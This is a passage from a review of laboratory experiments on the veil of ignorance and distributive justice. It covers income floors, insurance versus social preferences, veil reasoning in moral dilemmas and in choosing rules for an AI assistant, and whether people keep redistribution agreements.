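People can also revise their views about distribution without talking to anyone. In *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023) randomly assigned each of 2,295 British participants one of five principles, including a Rawlsian and a utilitarian one, and asked whether they wanted their choices to comply with it. Participants then chose between income distributions for strangers. The researchers pointed out the conflict to half of the participants whose choices violated a principle they had endorsed, and let them change the choices, drop the principle, do both or do neither.

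When confronted with a conflict, most people dropped the principle. The exception was a rule that money should move from a richer person to a poorer one whenever nothing is lost in the transfer, which most of its supporters kept. Among people questioned about the Rawlsian principle, the conflict also narrowed disagreement on redistribution, basic income and inheritance tax.

If people give up abstract principles this easily when they see what follows from them, we learn little from a ranking based on a few sentences of description. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants at least saw the consequences in their four paid choices. While they studied the rules, the floor constraint lost 19 percent of its original supporters, and the other three lost between 34 and 54 percent. The floor constraint thus kept its support fairly well when participants saw particular cases, but Andersson and colleagues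 did not test it, so nobody has put it through the harder test.

### The test of impartiality

Participants still knew who they were, so their backgrounds could have influenced their choices. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore proposed as a criterion that if the conditions produce impartial reasoning, a person's background should not predict the choice. If different types of people chose different principles, none of those principles could be described as the one impartial people choose.

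They also required that participants differ enough from one another for the test to be meaningful, and that a group's choice reflect its members' preferences, since otherwise the procedure might be forcing the result.

The background characteristics, alone or together, did not significantly predict which principle a group chose. This is a weak test because only 18 of the 81 groups chose anything other than a floor constraint, which left little variation to predict. The data on individuals provide a better test. Among more than 370 participants, background explained about 3 percent of the variation in initial support for the floor constraint and 3.5 percent for maximizing the average, and its influence shrank as the session went on.

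But people who all arrive with the same conventional opinion would pass this test too. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that their Polish and North American participants differed in many ways. The Polish students were about two years older on average, cared much less about earning money from the experiment and were more inclined to attribute lifetime income to luck. Yet location explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in support for the floor constraint. Students in different countries apparently liked the rule about equally from the beginning, in which case the experiment had no national differences in opinion to filter out. The test can expose a partial choice, but passing it does not show that impartial reasoning produced the choice.

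Political attitudes had more influence than background did. Support for redistribution correlated at −0.29 with initial support for maximizing the average, but at only 0.09 with support for the floor constraint. Republican Party supporters liked maximizing the average more than other participants did. Frohlich and Oppenheimer say that these attitudes also predicted which principle a group chose, although the model in their appendix is not statistically significant by the usual standard. They welcome the connection because they regard attitudes to redistribution as preferences that a group's choice should reflect.

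The two correlations differ because maximizing the average rules out any guaranteed minimum, which gives people who support redistribution a clear reason to reject it. A floor constraint leaves the size of the minimum open, so supporters and opponents of redistribution can both support it. The principle would then pass the test because it puts off deciding how large the minimum should be, which is where politics matters most.

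### Does bargaining excuse the number?

Groups' politics strongly predicted how high they set the floor. Each additional point in a group's average support for redistribution, on a scale from 4 to 20, went with a floor about $1,885 higher. The correlation was 0.53 among the North American groups and 0.56 among the Polish ones, so a difference between the two regions does not fully explain it. If participants' politics and country should not predict an impartial choice, then the groups did not choose the height of the floor impartially.

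Frohlich and Oppenheimer respond that the number came from bargaining. A high floor gives more weight to need, and a low one to incentives and what people have earned, so people who weigh these differently have to settle on a figure by "pulling and hauling". They add that Rawls and Harsanyi expected such bargaining but could not work out its result by reasoning alone, which is one more reason to run experiments.

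This reply is partly convincing, because two people can both be impartial and still disagree about how much need should count against desert. A difference in values therefore does not show that anyone was favouring themselves. But Rawls does not support the reply, because his parties do not know their own values and so have nothing to bargain over. The laboratory discussions produced a compromise among the values of five particular people, and a different five would have set a different minimum. The experiments therefore support guaranteeing some minimum much better than they support any particular one.

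The strength of the link with attitudes is also a little uncertain, because participants answered the questions about redistribution at the end of the session, after their group had chosen a floor and they had received their payoffs. Discussing and agreeing on a generous floor might have led participants to report more support for redistribution. An experimenter has to decide who goes into which group to find out whether the people in a group affect the floor it sets.

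### Changing who is in the group

Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert's *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* (2013) reports an experiment on gender and group decisions. They adapted the paid-work version of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's design and ran it with 470 people in 94 groups of five, at one site on the Atlantic coast of the United States and another in the Mountain West. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by unanimity or majority rule. Each group chose a principle of redistribution and set a poverty line in dollars. The participants were students and local residents, all of them non-Hispanic white people.

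These participants came with much the same opinions as the students of the 1980s. Before the discussion, 11 percent ranked maximizing the floor first and 16 percent ranked no redistribution first, according to the online appendix to *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* No redistribution is the paid-work version's equivalent of maximizing the average. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's first ranking, the figures were 10 and 20 percent. For 58 percent of participants, the group chose the principle they had preferred before the discussion.

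A group's gender composition and voting rule together affected who took part in discussion. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found that women generally spoke less than men and that other members thought them less influential. The gap disappeared when women were a majority under majority rule, or a minority in a group that had to be unanimous. Karpowitz and colleagues explain that a group needing everyone's consent cannot ignore its minority. Unanimity also protects outnumbered men, so women in the majority gain nothing from it.

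The subjects of conversation changed as well. Mendelberg and colleagues counted words about children, families, the poor and the needy, because surveys show that women give these subjects a higher priority than men do. Under majority rule, women used about 6 such words per thousand when men outnumbered them and 15 when women were the majority. Under unanimity the figure was about 11 in both cases. Men in majority-rule groups also mentioned children more often when more women were present. In groups with one woman, 19 percent of the men mentioned children at least once, compared with 62 percent in groups with four women. So even when nobody knows what they will earn, the considerations people raise depend on who is present and which voting rule the group uses.

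The evidence that this changed the floor is weaker. The average floor was $27,074, and individual groups ranged from zero to $50,000. Under majority rule, mixed groups with a majority of women set floors $3,580 higher than those with a majority of men. Under unanimity, the difference was only $87. All-female groups set the highest floors, averaging well above $30,000 under both rules.

The majority-rule result comes from only 31 groups and has a standard error of about $2,050. It is significant on the one-tailed test Mendelberg and colleagues used, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. The estimate for unanimous groups is even less precise, with a standard error of about $2,500, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few thousand dollars. The two estimates also don't differ reliably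 from each other. The experiment clearly shows that a group's composition and voting rule affect what people talk about, and it provides some evidence that they affect how much the group guarantees to the poor.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer required unanimity in nearly all their sessions, which should have kept a minority from being ignored. But politics still influenced the outcome under a unanimity rule in Mendelberg and colleagues' later experiment. Mixed groups with a liberal majority set income floors about $8,300 higher than the other mixed groups under that rule.

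## What does not knowing one's own position do by itself?

Hiding people's positions from them makes their choices less self-serving, but it doesn't determine which impartial rule they adopt. In some experiments the veil moved people toward the greatest total benefit, and in others toward helping the worst-off.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer could not measure the effect of the veil because all their groups chose behind it. To isolate that effect, researchers need to compare people behind the veil with people who face the same choice but know their own positions. In most experiments that make this comparison, participants also decide alone, without arguing, bargaining or voting.

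### Insurance or concern for others

A veil stops people from favouring themselves, but it also turns the choice into a gamble, since the chooser may end up in the worst position. Someone who picks an equal distribution may care about whoever ends up worst off, or may only be insuring against being that person. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated the two motives by having people make the same gamble with and without somebody else's money at stake. The detailed figures are in the working-paper version, Hörisch (2008).

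Participants decided how to divide 12 euros between two roles, A and B. A starts with all the money, and B receives only half of whatever A gives up. The total is largest if A gives up nothing, which leaves A with 12 euros and B with none. If A gives up 8 euros, each has 4 euros, and a third of the original money is lost.

There were three versions of the task:

- **Known role:** the participant is A and decides how much to give to another person.
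- **Veil:** the participant decides before a random draw makes them A or B, and another person takes the other role.
- **Gamble:** the same as the veil version, except that nobody takes the other role and nobody receives its money.

In the veil and gamble versions, a participant can expect on average

½(12 − *x*) + ½(*x*/2) = 6 − *x*/4

so each euro transferred costs 25 cents on average and narrows the gap between the good and the bad outcome. A participant who only wants insurance should transfer the same amount in both versions. Any difference has to come from the presence of the other person.

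The participants were 167 students in Mannheim. All of them played the gamble, 131 also played the veil version, and the other 36 played the known-role version. The table shows the average transfer in euros.

| | Known role | Gamble | Veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.61 | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Men | 0.76 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| Women | 2.37 | 3.69 | 5.00 |

People transferred more than twice as much behind the veil as they did when they knew they were A. But they transferred nearly as much in the gamble, where nobody else could benefit, so most of the increase looks like insurance. The remaining difference is not statistically significant when all the decisions in one version are compared with all those in the other, but it is significant when the comparison is between each person's own transfers in the two versions, for the 131 people who played both. Of these people, 44 percent transferred the same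 amount in both versions, 35 percent transferred more behind the veil and 21 percent transferred less. Adding a second person therefore made some participants more concerned with equality and others more concerned with the total.

The working paper attributes the extra concern for equality to women, whose average transfer rose by 1.31 euros behind the veil, while men's hardly changed. The published article's abstract mentions only "many subjects", which seems wiser because only 40 women played the veil version and the test for a difference between the sexes narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Many men also changed their transfers, but in opposite directions, with 24 percent transferring more behind the veil and 23 percent transferring less.

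Only 14 percent chose full equality behind the veil, which is what maximin requires here. Hörisch nonetheless thinks these 18 people answer the old objection to Rawls that only someone with an unlimited fear of risk would follow maximin. Fourteen of them had accepted some risk in the gamble, so they apparently chose equality for the other person's sake. That is a fair point about people, but it does not help Rawls much, because his parties are trying to do as well as they can for themselves. A participant who gives up money out of concern for a stranger is acting on a motive that the original position excludes.

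If the two people have the same tastes, their average utility behind the veil is ½*u*(12 − *x*) + ½*u*(*x*/2), which is also the participant's own expected utility in the gamble. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore treat the two versions as the same problem, but fewer than half of the participants did.

Other experiments of this type have had similar results. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) describe two in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of questionnaires and laboratory studies. Heufer and colleagues had 92 students in Xiamen make 40 choices behind a veil and 40 matching gambles. For 51 students there was no detectable difference between the two, while 24 gave more to the poorer position behind the veil and 17 gave less. Frignani and Ponti assigned 192 students in Alicante to one of three versions like those in Mannheim and estimated how much average income people would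 give up to reduce the spread of incomes by one unit. The estimates were 0.27 units with known roles, 0.35 behind the veil and 0.32 in the gamble, and the last two do not differ significantly. Someone willing to give up 0.35 units would still slightly prefer incomes of 70 and 32 to a guaranteed 44 for both positions.

So around half of the people in Mannheim and Xiamen treated the veil only as a lottery. *Social preferences*, the economists' term for concern about what others receive, influenced the rest, but not all in the same direction.

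### Veil reasoning and the greater good

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Some participants considered a moral dilemma from behind a veil before giving their opinion of the ordinary version. In the simpler experiments, the comparison group saw only the ordinary version.

One of the dilemmas was the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Few people approve of pushing. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes the exercise, in which participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people and said what they would want purely for their own sake. They would have a 5 in 6 chance of living if the person was pushed and a 1 in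 6 chance otherwise. People who did this exercise first were more likely to approve of pushing in the ordinary case.

The exercise had a similar effect on a medical dilemma, on a policy for self-driving cars and on a real donation. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes the donation, in which participants could give $200 to a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India or to one that would cure one person in the United States. People in the veil group read that they had a two in three chance of being one of the Indians and a one in three chance of being the American, and they were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

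Huang and colleagues tested whether the exercise merely got people to do arithmetic or to imagine themselves in someone else's place. They asked 735 participants about a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined having a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, while the comparison group did the same exercise with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The veil group gave more support to saving the pedestrians, which shows that the particular odds matter. But the reversed odds may have pushed the comparison group toward saving the passenger, so the gap could overstate the veil's own effect. They report that their other experiments ruled out anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial figure or answer.

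The later paper shows more directly that the veil reduces self-serving judgment, because it compares people with different interests. In its scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left during the Covid-19 pandemic. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whichever of them gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants said whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient. Those in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. The table shows the share who answered yes in the larger of two studies, which had 1,256 participants after exclusions.

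| Participant's age | No exercise | After the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Without the exercise, younger participants were twice as likely as older ones to favour the young patient, but among those who did it, age made no difference. The figure for older people should be read with care, because 37 of the 74 who did the exercise failed a comprehension check and are missing from the table, compared with 9 of the 82 who did not do it. When Huang and colleagues included everyone, approval among older participants was 33 percent without the exercise and 55 percent with it, which is a smaller effect but still a large one.

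### An AI assistant and the worst-off

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) found that the veil increased support for the worst-off. They ran five online studies with 2,508 UK residents, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension test. Participants harvested trees in groups of four and earned a bonus for each tree. Their fields ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members of each group were computer programs, although in four of the five studies participants believed the others were people.

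Each participant chose the rule an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. One rule was to collect as many trees as possible, which sent the assistant to the dense fields. The other was to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

In the second study, which analyzed 776 people, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing the rule for the worst-off by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their field chose that rule, about 72 percent of those behind the veil would choose it. In the third study, where participants steered a figure around a field in real time, the veil multiplied the odds by 2.2. The first study produced a factor of 9.3, but that study was much smaller, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6.

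The fifth study kept the bar charts showing what each member would get but replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil then had no significant effect on choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to reason morally about a principle. Alternatively, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may evoke sympathy that a short bar on a chart does not. The analysis included 196 people, so it could also have missed an effect of the size found in the second and third studies. Either way, the result is a reason to be careful about wording, as is the Frohlich and Oppenheimer booklet, whose description probably counted against the same principle.

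Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent and political views for less than 3 percent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness and only secondarily through risk.

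These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Participants gave their reasons after they had chosen, and someone who has just told a machine to help the disadvantaged is very likely to call the decision fair. The stated reason therefore nearly restates the choice, whereas the measure of risk came from a general questionnaire. Hörisch used a better method, observing what people do when only their own money is at risk, and found a much larger role for risk.

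The fourth study comes close to her gamble version. The veil still multiplied the odds of choosing the rule for the worst-off by 4.5 (with a plausible range from 1.4 to 16.8), even though participants knew that the other players were bots, so concern for other people's earnings cannot explain the effect. Participants may have been insuring themselves against ending up worst-off, or applying a habit of fair play even to bots, since many of them still explained their choice in terms of fairness.

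### Why the two sets of results differ

The experiments by Huang and colleagues seem to support Harsanyi, and those by Weidinger and colleagues seem to support Rawls, but participants in the two sets of experiments chose between different alternatives.

In the footbridge case, each person either lives or dies. Somebody dies whichever option the participant picks, so the options are tied under a rule based only on the worst outcome. Attitudes to risk don't matter either, because a cautious person and a reckless one will both take a 5 in 6 chance of living over a 1 in 6 chance. The donation case has the same structure, except that the bad outcome is blindness instead of death.

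In the ventilator case, the two theories' rules even agree, if one judges by length of life:

| Who gets the ventilator | Older patient dies at | Younger patient dies at | Average | Shorter life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older patient | 80 | 25 | 52.5 | 25 |
| Younger patient | 65 | 80 | 72.5 | 65 |

Giving the ventilator to the younger patient produces the higher average and also does more for whoever has the shorter life. Saving more years conflicts here with "first come, first served", and saving more lives in the footbridge case conflicts with a reluctance to use someone as a means of stopping a trolley. None of these choices requires making the worst-off worse off for a larger total. Weidinger and colleagues' participants did face that trade-off, so a person could consistently side with the majority in both sets of experiments.

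The studies also gave participants different instructions. Huang and colleagues stated the odds and told participants to answer the veiled question from pure self-interest, as Rawls and Harsanyi both suppose their choosers do. In the AI studies, participants knew that chance would assign the fields, so they could have worked out the odds. But the procedure did not lead them through the calculation or tell them to be selfish, so they were free to decide on grounds of fairness from the start.

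Participants also had little to lose by choosing fairly. The maximum harvesting bonus was £1.50, so a participant who gave up some expected income to help the worst-off lost very little. The dilemmas concerned life and death, but apart from the donation they were imaginary, so participants risked nothing by agreeing to die. Other researchers have tried to restore high stakes or to hide the probabilities, and their results matter for judging Rawls.

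Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. This claim goes further than their experiments, which show only that people become more willing to set aside a rule such as "first come, first served" once they have imagined being each person affected. A consequentialist may also give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, and these dilemmas cannot show whether people would do so.

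The veil does not always move people toward equality when money is at stake. *Chance versus choice*, by Bone, Crosetto and colleagues, reviews several earlier experiments with mixed results. Herne and Suojanen found that people were no more inclined toward maximin behind a veil than when they knew their positions. In an experiment by Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, one participant set a tax rate and another decided how hard to work. Behind the veil, people cared more about efficiency and put tighter limits on the power to tax. A high tax in that setting can reduce the pair's combined earnings, so a person who might end up in either role has a reason to want a lower one.

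### Behind the veil or outside the society

Experimenters can also make people impartial by having them decide for a society they don't belong to. An outside observer gains nothing from any position in that society and runs no risk of ending up in a bad one. If the veil's only effect were to make people impartial, people behind it should make the same choices as outside observers.

Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that people behind a veil of ignorance judge differently from outsiders. In a questionnaire by Amiel and colleagues, students compared lists of incomes for the five regions of an imaginary country, either as outsiders or as if they had an equal chance of living in each region. The questionnaire tested whether they followed the transfer principle, which holds that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one improves a distribution as long as the richer person stays richer. Outsiders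 generally followed the principle more often than people behind the veil did, although students in Israel did not fit the pattern. In a survey of 300 residents of the Barcelona area, people who decided as outsiders which patients to treat put more weight on preventing deaths than people who imagined they might be one of the patients.

The gap is sometimes small. Traub and colleagues had students in Hannover rank 12 income distributions, some as members of the group behind a veil and others as planners for the group. Choices agreed with the transfer principle 58 percent of the time behind the veil and 62 percent among planners. Both groups gave the highest scores to the two distributions with the highest minimum income, 35,000, and one of the lowest to the distribution with the highest average, in which the poorest person got nothing. The two favourites also had fairly high averages, so they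 were attractive for more than one reason. But both groups also preferred several distributions with an average of 30,000 and a minimum of at least 20,000 to two with averages of 36,000 or more and a minimum of 7,500.

These people gave considerable weight to the bottom of the distribution whether or not they might end up there. Even so, the differences in the other studies mean that a veiled choice reflects someone's attitude to risk as well as their opinion about fairness, while an outside observer's choice leaves out the attitude to risk.

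### Less selfish, further apart

Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, found that removing self-interest can push people further apart, even though they no longer have rival positions to protect. He ran an experiment with 640 people, mostly students in Bonn, and half of them made decisions that affected a partner. In each of 36 choices, the decider could take the more profitable option or give up 10 tokens to raise or lower the partner's income. Before they knew who would decide, some participants had said which option in each choice was morally right. They then saw their answers on the screen while making the real decisions.

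Deciders who had stated their moral views gave up 71 tokens on average, compared with 37 among those who had not. Their choices also varied more. When the decider was poorer than the partner, the standard deviation of the choices rose from 33 to 44. Kurschilgen repeated the comparison with people who had seen how earlier participants chose, and found increases of about the same proportion.

His explanation is a simple model in which people weigh money against a moral ideal. Leaving out the wish to conform, suppose everyone's most profitable choice is *c*, one person's ideal is *x*, and the weights on money and morality are *m* and *k*. That person chooses

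(*mc* + *kx*)/(*m* + *k*)

and someone with a different ideal, *y*, will differ from this choice by |*x* − *y*| × *k*/(*m* + *k*). The gap grows as morality gets more weight. Money pulls everyone toward the same option, so people who care about little else look alike, and they move apart as they begin to act on their principles.

The deciders held different ideals. Behind the veil, 47 percent leaned toward the largest total, 18 percent toward the best result for the poorer person, and 18 percent toward equality. Another 14 percent thought the selfish option was morally right. Some who favoured the total would have the decider go from 110 tokens to 100 to raise the partner's income from 120 to 204. Some who favoured equality would have the decider go from 90 to 80 to cut the partner's income from 180 to 96.

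Kurschilgen changed several things at once, so we cannot attribute the whole effect on later choices to the veil. Participants also answered a moral question and later saw their answers again, and no group answered that question after learning its role. The effect may come mostly from being reminded of one's principles. Whatever caused it, participants who did not know whether they would decide or receive still disagreed about whether a larger total, a better minimum or a smaller gap mattered most. A laboratory veil can make a 70-year-old judge a ventilator case much as a 20-year-old does, but people keep the ideas of fairness they already had.

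## Do people still accept the principle once they know their place?

Support for an income floor hardly changed after participants had earned money and paid tax to fund it. But the tax was usually light, and the experimenters deducted it before paying anyone. In a later experiment, people could break an agreement without penalty, and about 40 percent did.

People may stop accepting a rule they chose behind the veil, because the veil hides facts that would give them a reason to object. It is easy to accept a tax on high earners before you know whether you are one, but after doing the work, you may feel that the money is yours. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this feeling in 1974, arguing that people are entitled to what they earn through their efforts and talents, and that a principle requiring a particular pattern of incomes violates their rights.

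Frohlich and Oppenheimer turned this into what they called the alienation hypothesis, that people's satisfaction with their group's decision will fall as they experience redistribution. They thought recipients as well as taxpayers might become dissatisfied, since the poorest might find the guaranteed minimum too low. An experiment can test this prediction, but it cannot refute Nozick's moral claim, because a tax might violate people's rights even if they don't mind paying it. Nozick also had no objection to people agreeing to share their earnings, so his worry applies best to people who had no say in the rule.

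### Working under the rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran 28 sessions with paid work, which they discuss in their book and in an article, *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production* (1990). Participants learned that their income would depend on how well they did at a task, but not whether the task would be physical, verbal or mathematical, so they could not tell who would earn the most. In 18 sessions the group chose a rule, unanimously in 13 and by majority in five. In the other ten, the experimenters imposed a floor of $9,900 a year, which was close to the average floor in earlier sessions.

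Participants then corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe as arduous. They had four minutes to find about twenty mistakes in each passage. They earned 25 cents for each of the first four corrections, $1.50 for each of the next four and $3 for each one after that. The experimenters converted earnings into yearly incomes, at $8,320 for each dollar, and taxed people above the floor to top up those below it. Participants completed three rounds and answered questions about the rule after each one.

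At that rate of conversion, the $9,900 floor was worth $1.19 a round. If the members of a group made 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 corrections, close to the actual averages, they would earn $0.50, $1, $4, $7 and $13. Raising the two lowest to $1.19 would cost 88 cents, less than 4 percent of the $24 that the other three earned. Some groups chose higher floors, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer say taxes were sometimes sizable. The highest floor, $23,400, would cost the same three people about 17 percent of their earnings. But a typical high earner under the imposed floor gave up very little, so the experiment was a mild test of whether people resent redistribution.

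### Support and satisfaction

The figures on support cover 105 people, from the ten groups with an imposed floor and 11 that chose a floor constraint without qualification. Before the work began, 68 of them ranked the floor constraint first. After three rounds, 66 did, as six people had dropped it and four had adopted it. Maximizing the average, which meant no redistribution, was the only rule to gain support, rising from 20 first-place rankings to 24. This shift is consistent with Nozick's argument, but a change of four people could easily be chance.

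Satisfaction was also stable. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). Taxpayers are people who paid more than they received over the three rounds, and recipients are people who received more.

| | Before work | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 3.98 | 3.85 | 3.81 | 4.00 |
| Recipients | 3.57 | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.71 |

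Many answers are missing, so the averages don't always cover the same people. For example, the first figure for taxpayers comes from 47 people and the last from 64. Among those who answered both before the work and at the end, satisfaction rose by 0.02 points for taxpayers and 0.14 for recipients. Taxpayers were already more satisfied than recipients before anyone knew who would pay, so their higher score at the end is weak evidence of how they felt about paying.

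The averages also do not result from large swings in opposite directions cancelling out. Of the 101 people with enough answers to compare, 58 never changed their level of satisfaction, and four changed but returned to their starting level. Another 21 ended up more satisfied and 18 less satisfied.

These results count against the alienation hypothesis, at least in the short run. However, participants received their wages after tax, along with a statement of what they had earned. Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that people might have reacted differently if they had received their full wages and then had to hand some back. Participants also did only twelve minutes of paid work, which gave them little time to develop a sense of entitlement, and they had spent none of their own time or money preparing for it.

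### Chosen and imposed rules

People who had helped choose the rule were more satisfied with it than people who had the floor imposed on them. Before the work, the two groups averaged 3.94 and 3.33. After the last round, the averages were 3.90 and 3.60, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that experiencing the floor won over some of the people who had not chosen it.

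The data are too sparse to support that explanation. Only 15 of the 50 people in the imposed groups have a recorded answer for each of the first three points, while 42 have one for the last. The higher final average may just reflect the extra 27 people. The missing answers are unfortunate because the imposed groups best fit Nozick's worry. The rankings are more complete and show no significant loss of support for the floor constraint in those groups, though only half of their members had initially ranked it first.

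People who had chosen their rule were also more confident in how they ranked the principles. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.97 before the work and 4.13 after it, compared with 3.46 and 3.67 in groups whose rule was imposed. Frohlich and Oppenheimer say that the difference grew as people experienced the effects of their choice, but by these figures it shrank slightly, from 0.51 to 0.46. Most of the extra confidence therefore existed before anyone had earned or paid anything. During the work, confidence rose from 3.84 to 4.26 in groups that had decided unanimously and stayed at 4.04 in majority-rule groups.

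### Effects on output

Even a popular floor could fail if it discouraged people from working, because there would be less and less income to share. Average output rose from 5.78 corrections in the first round to 6.65 in the last. Practice may explain some of this, but the increase was much larger in groups that had chosen their rule (from 5.82 to 7.02) than in groups that had not (from 5.70 to 6.02). The last-round difference between the two sets of groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

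Nearly all of that difference came from recipients:

| Average corrections | First round | Last round | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers, rule chosen | 7.51 | 8.32 | 47 |
| Taxpayers, rule imposed | 7.52 | 8.17 | 29 |
| Recipients, rule chosen | 3.66 | 5.42 | 38 |
| Recipients, rule imposed | 3.20 | 3.05 | 21 |

Frohlich and Oppenheimer take this as a sign of commitment, since recipients could have worked less for the same pay. That was true only of people who had no hope of reaching five corrections. Under a $9,900 floor, the first four corrections added nothing to a person's pay, but the fifth roughly doubled it, from $1.19 to almost $2.50. Someone who usually made three or four corrections therefore had a selfish reason to try harder. But recipients in the imposed groups had the same incentive and did not improve, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

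It is hard to say what else made the difference. The imposed groups had neither discussion nor choice, so their members may have felt less loyalty to one another. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that loyalty created by discussion should have raised output immediately, but the two sets of groups did about equally well in the first round. Their argument is reasonable, but they concede elsewhere in the book that their design cannot separate the effects of discussion and choice. The recipients are also not perfectly comparable, because groups that chose their own rule set floors anywhere from $3,600 to $23,400, and a few limited the range of incomes instead. The same output could therefore make someone a recipient in one group and a taxpayer in another.

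Output also depended on whether people liked the rule. Recipients who ranked their group's rule first went from 2.55 corrections to 4.90, while those who preferred another rule went from 3.33 to 2.73. Taxpayers who liked the rule improved from 7.68 to 8.51, and those who did not stayed at about 6.8. This comparison includes only 44 recipients, and people who disliked the rule may have differed in other ways. Still, the people who lost motivation seem to have been low earners who did not want their group's rule, rather than the high earners Nozick had in mind.

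Frohlich and Oppenheimer caution that their participants were students, that sessions lasted only an hour or two, and that nobody had to decide whether to invest in future earnings. A tax might not stop someone from correcting spelling for another four minutes but could still affect whether they spend years training for a job.

### Keeping an agreement that nobody enforces

Participants in these sessions had to pay the tax even if they disliked it. In *Liberal egalitarian justice in the distribution of a common output*, Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would stick to a rule when they were free to ignore it. They had 236 students in Granada work in pairs, converting words into number codes for €0.15 a word. One member of each pair, chosen at random, had ten minutes, and the other had six.

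In two versions of the experiment, pairs had to agree on one of five rules for dividing their joint earnings before they knew which member would get extra time. After the work, each member privately proposed a division, and a random draw decided whose proposal took effect. Either member could ignore the agreement and claim everything. In a third version, pairs did the same work and proposed divisions privately, but made no agreement beforehand.

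To see how the rules differ, suppose the person with ten minutes codes 40 words in the first six minutes and 20 in the last four, while the other person codes 30. Together they earn €13.50.

| Rule | Person with 10 minutes | Person with 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | €6.75 | €6.75 |
| One person gets everything | €13.50 or €0 | €0 or €13.50 |
| Each keeps what they produced | €9.00 | €4.50 |
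| Split only what the extra time produced | €7.50 | €6.00 |
| Divide by words per minute | €7.36 | €6.14 |

Degli Antoni and colleagues expected pairs to choose the fourth rule, and about 58 percent did. The researchers call it a redress rule because it makes up for the unequal time but still rewards people for producing more in the six minutes they both had. This compromise differs from an income floor, but the list did not include a floor, and these students were dividing earnings that depended partly on luck and partly on their own work.

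Of the 156 people who had made an agreement, 60 percent kept it. Among the 90 who had agreed on the redress rule, 55 applied it. The most common alternative, chosen by 13 of the 90, was Nozick's idea of entitlement, which lets each person keep what he or she has produced. Only four claimed everything. The article does not report how often people with ten minutes kept the agreement compared with people with six, which would have been a more direct test of whether the advantaged go back on it.

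Making an agreement seems to have changed people's choices. Those who had made one were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose the redress division than those who had not. The effect of bargained agreements is less certain, because it was no longer significant after a further adjustment for differences among the students in the three versions.

### Why discussion helped

Some pairs reached agreement by bargaining, sending each other proposals on a screen without any words. Others had five minutes of anonymous written chat. Compliance was 49 percent after bargaining and 71 percent after chat. The difference remained when Degli Antoni and colleagues controlled for people's backgrounds and the rule each pair had chosen, but in a further analysis it appeared only among men.

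They argue that people will give up money for a fair rule if they helped agree on it and expect the other person to follow it too. Talking makes this expectation more likely. After making their choices, participants guessed what their partner had done and what their partner expected of them, earning a euro for each correct guess. Those who thought that both they and their partner were expected to comply, and that their partner had complied, were much more likely to have complied themselves. Strategy does not explain this, because the partner's proposal had no effect on the payoff when a participant's own proposal was drawn.

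Degli Antoni and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that these beliefs entirely explain the advantage of chat. When they added beliefs to the analysis, the estimated effect of chat was no longer statistically significant, but it fell by only about a third, so other causes, such as sympathy for the partner, may also contribute. People also reported their beliefs after choosing, and someone who has just kept an agreement may assume that the other person did the same.

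An earlier experiment suggests that it also matters whom people make the agreement with. In *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi (2015) had 332 students in Milan and Trento divide 60 tokens in groups of four. Three members could each claim 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth got whatever was left. In most sessions, groups voted anonymously on a rule for the division before anyone knew who the powerless fourth member would be. In some of these sessions, the experimenters then moved one of the three powerful members to another group. People were less likely to follow a rule after joining a group whose agreement they had not been part of, even if their old group had agreed on the same rule.

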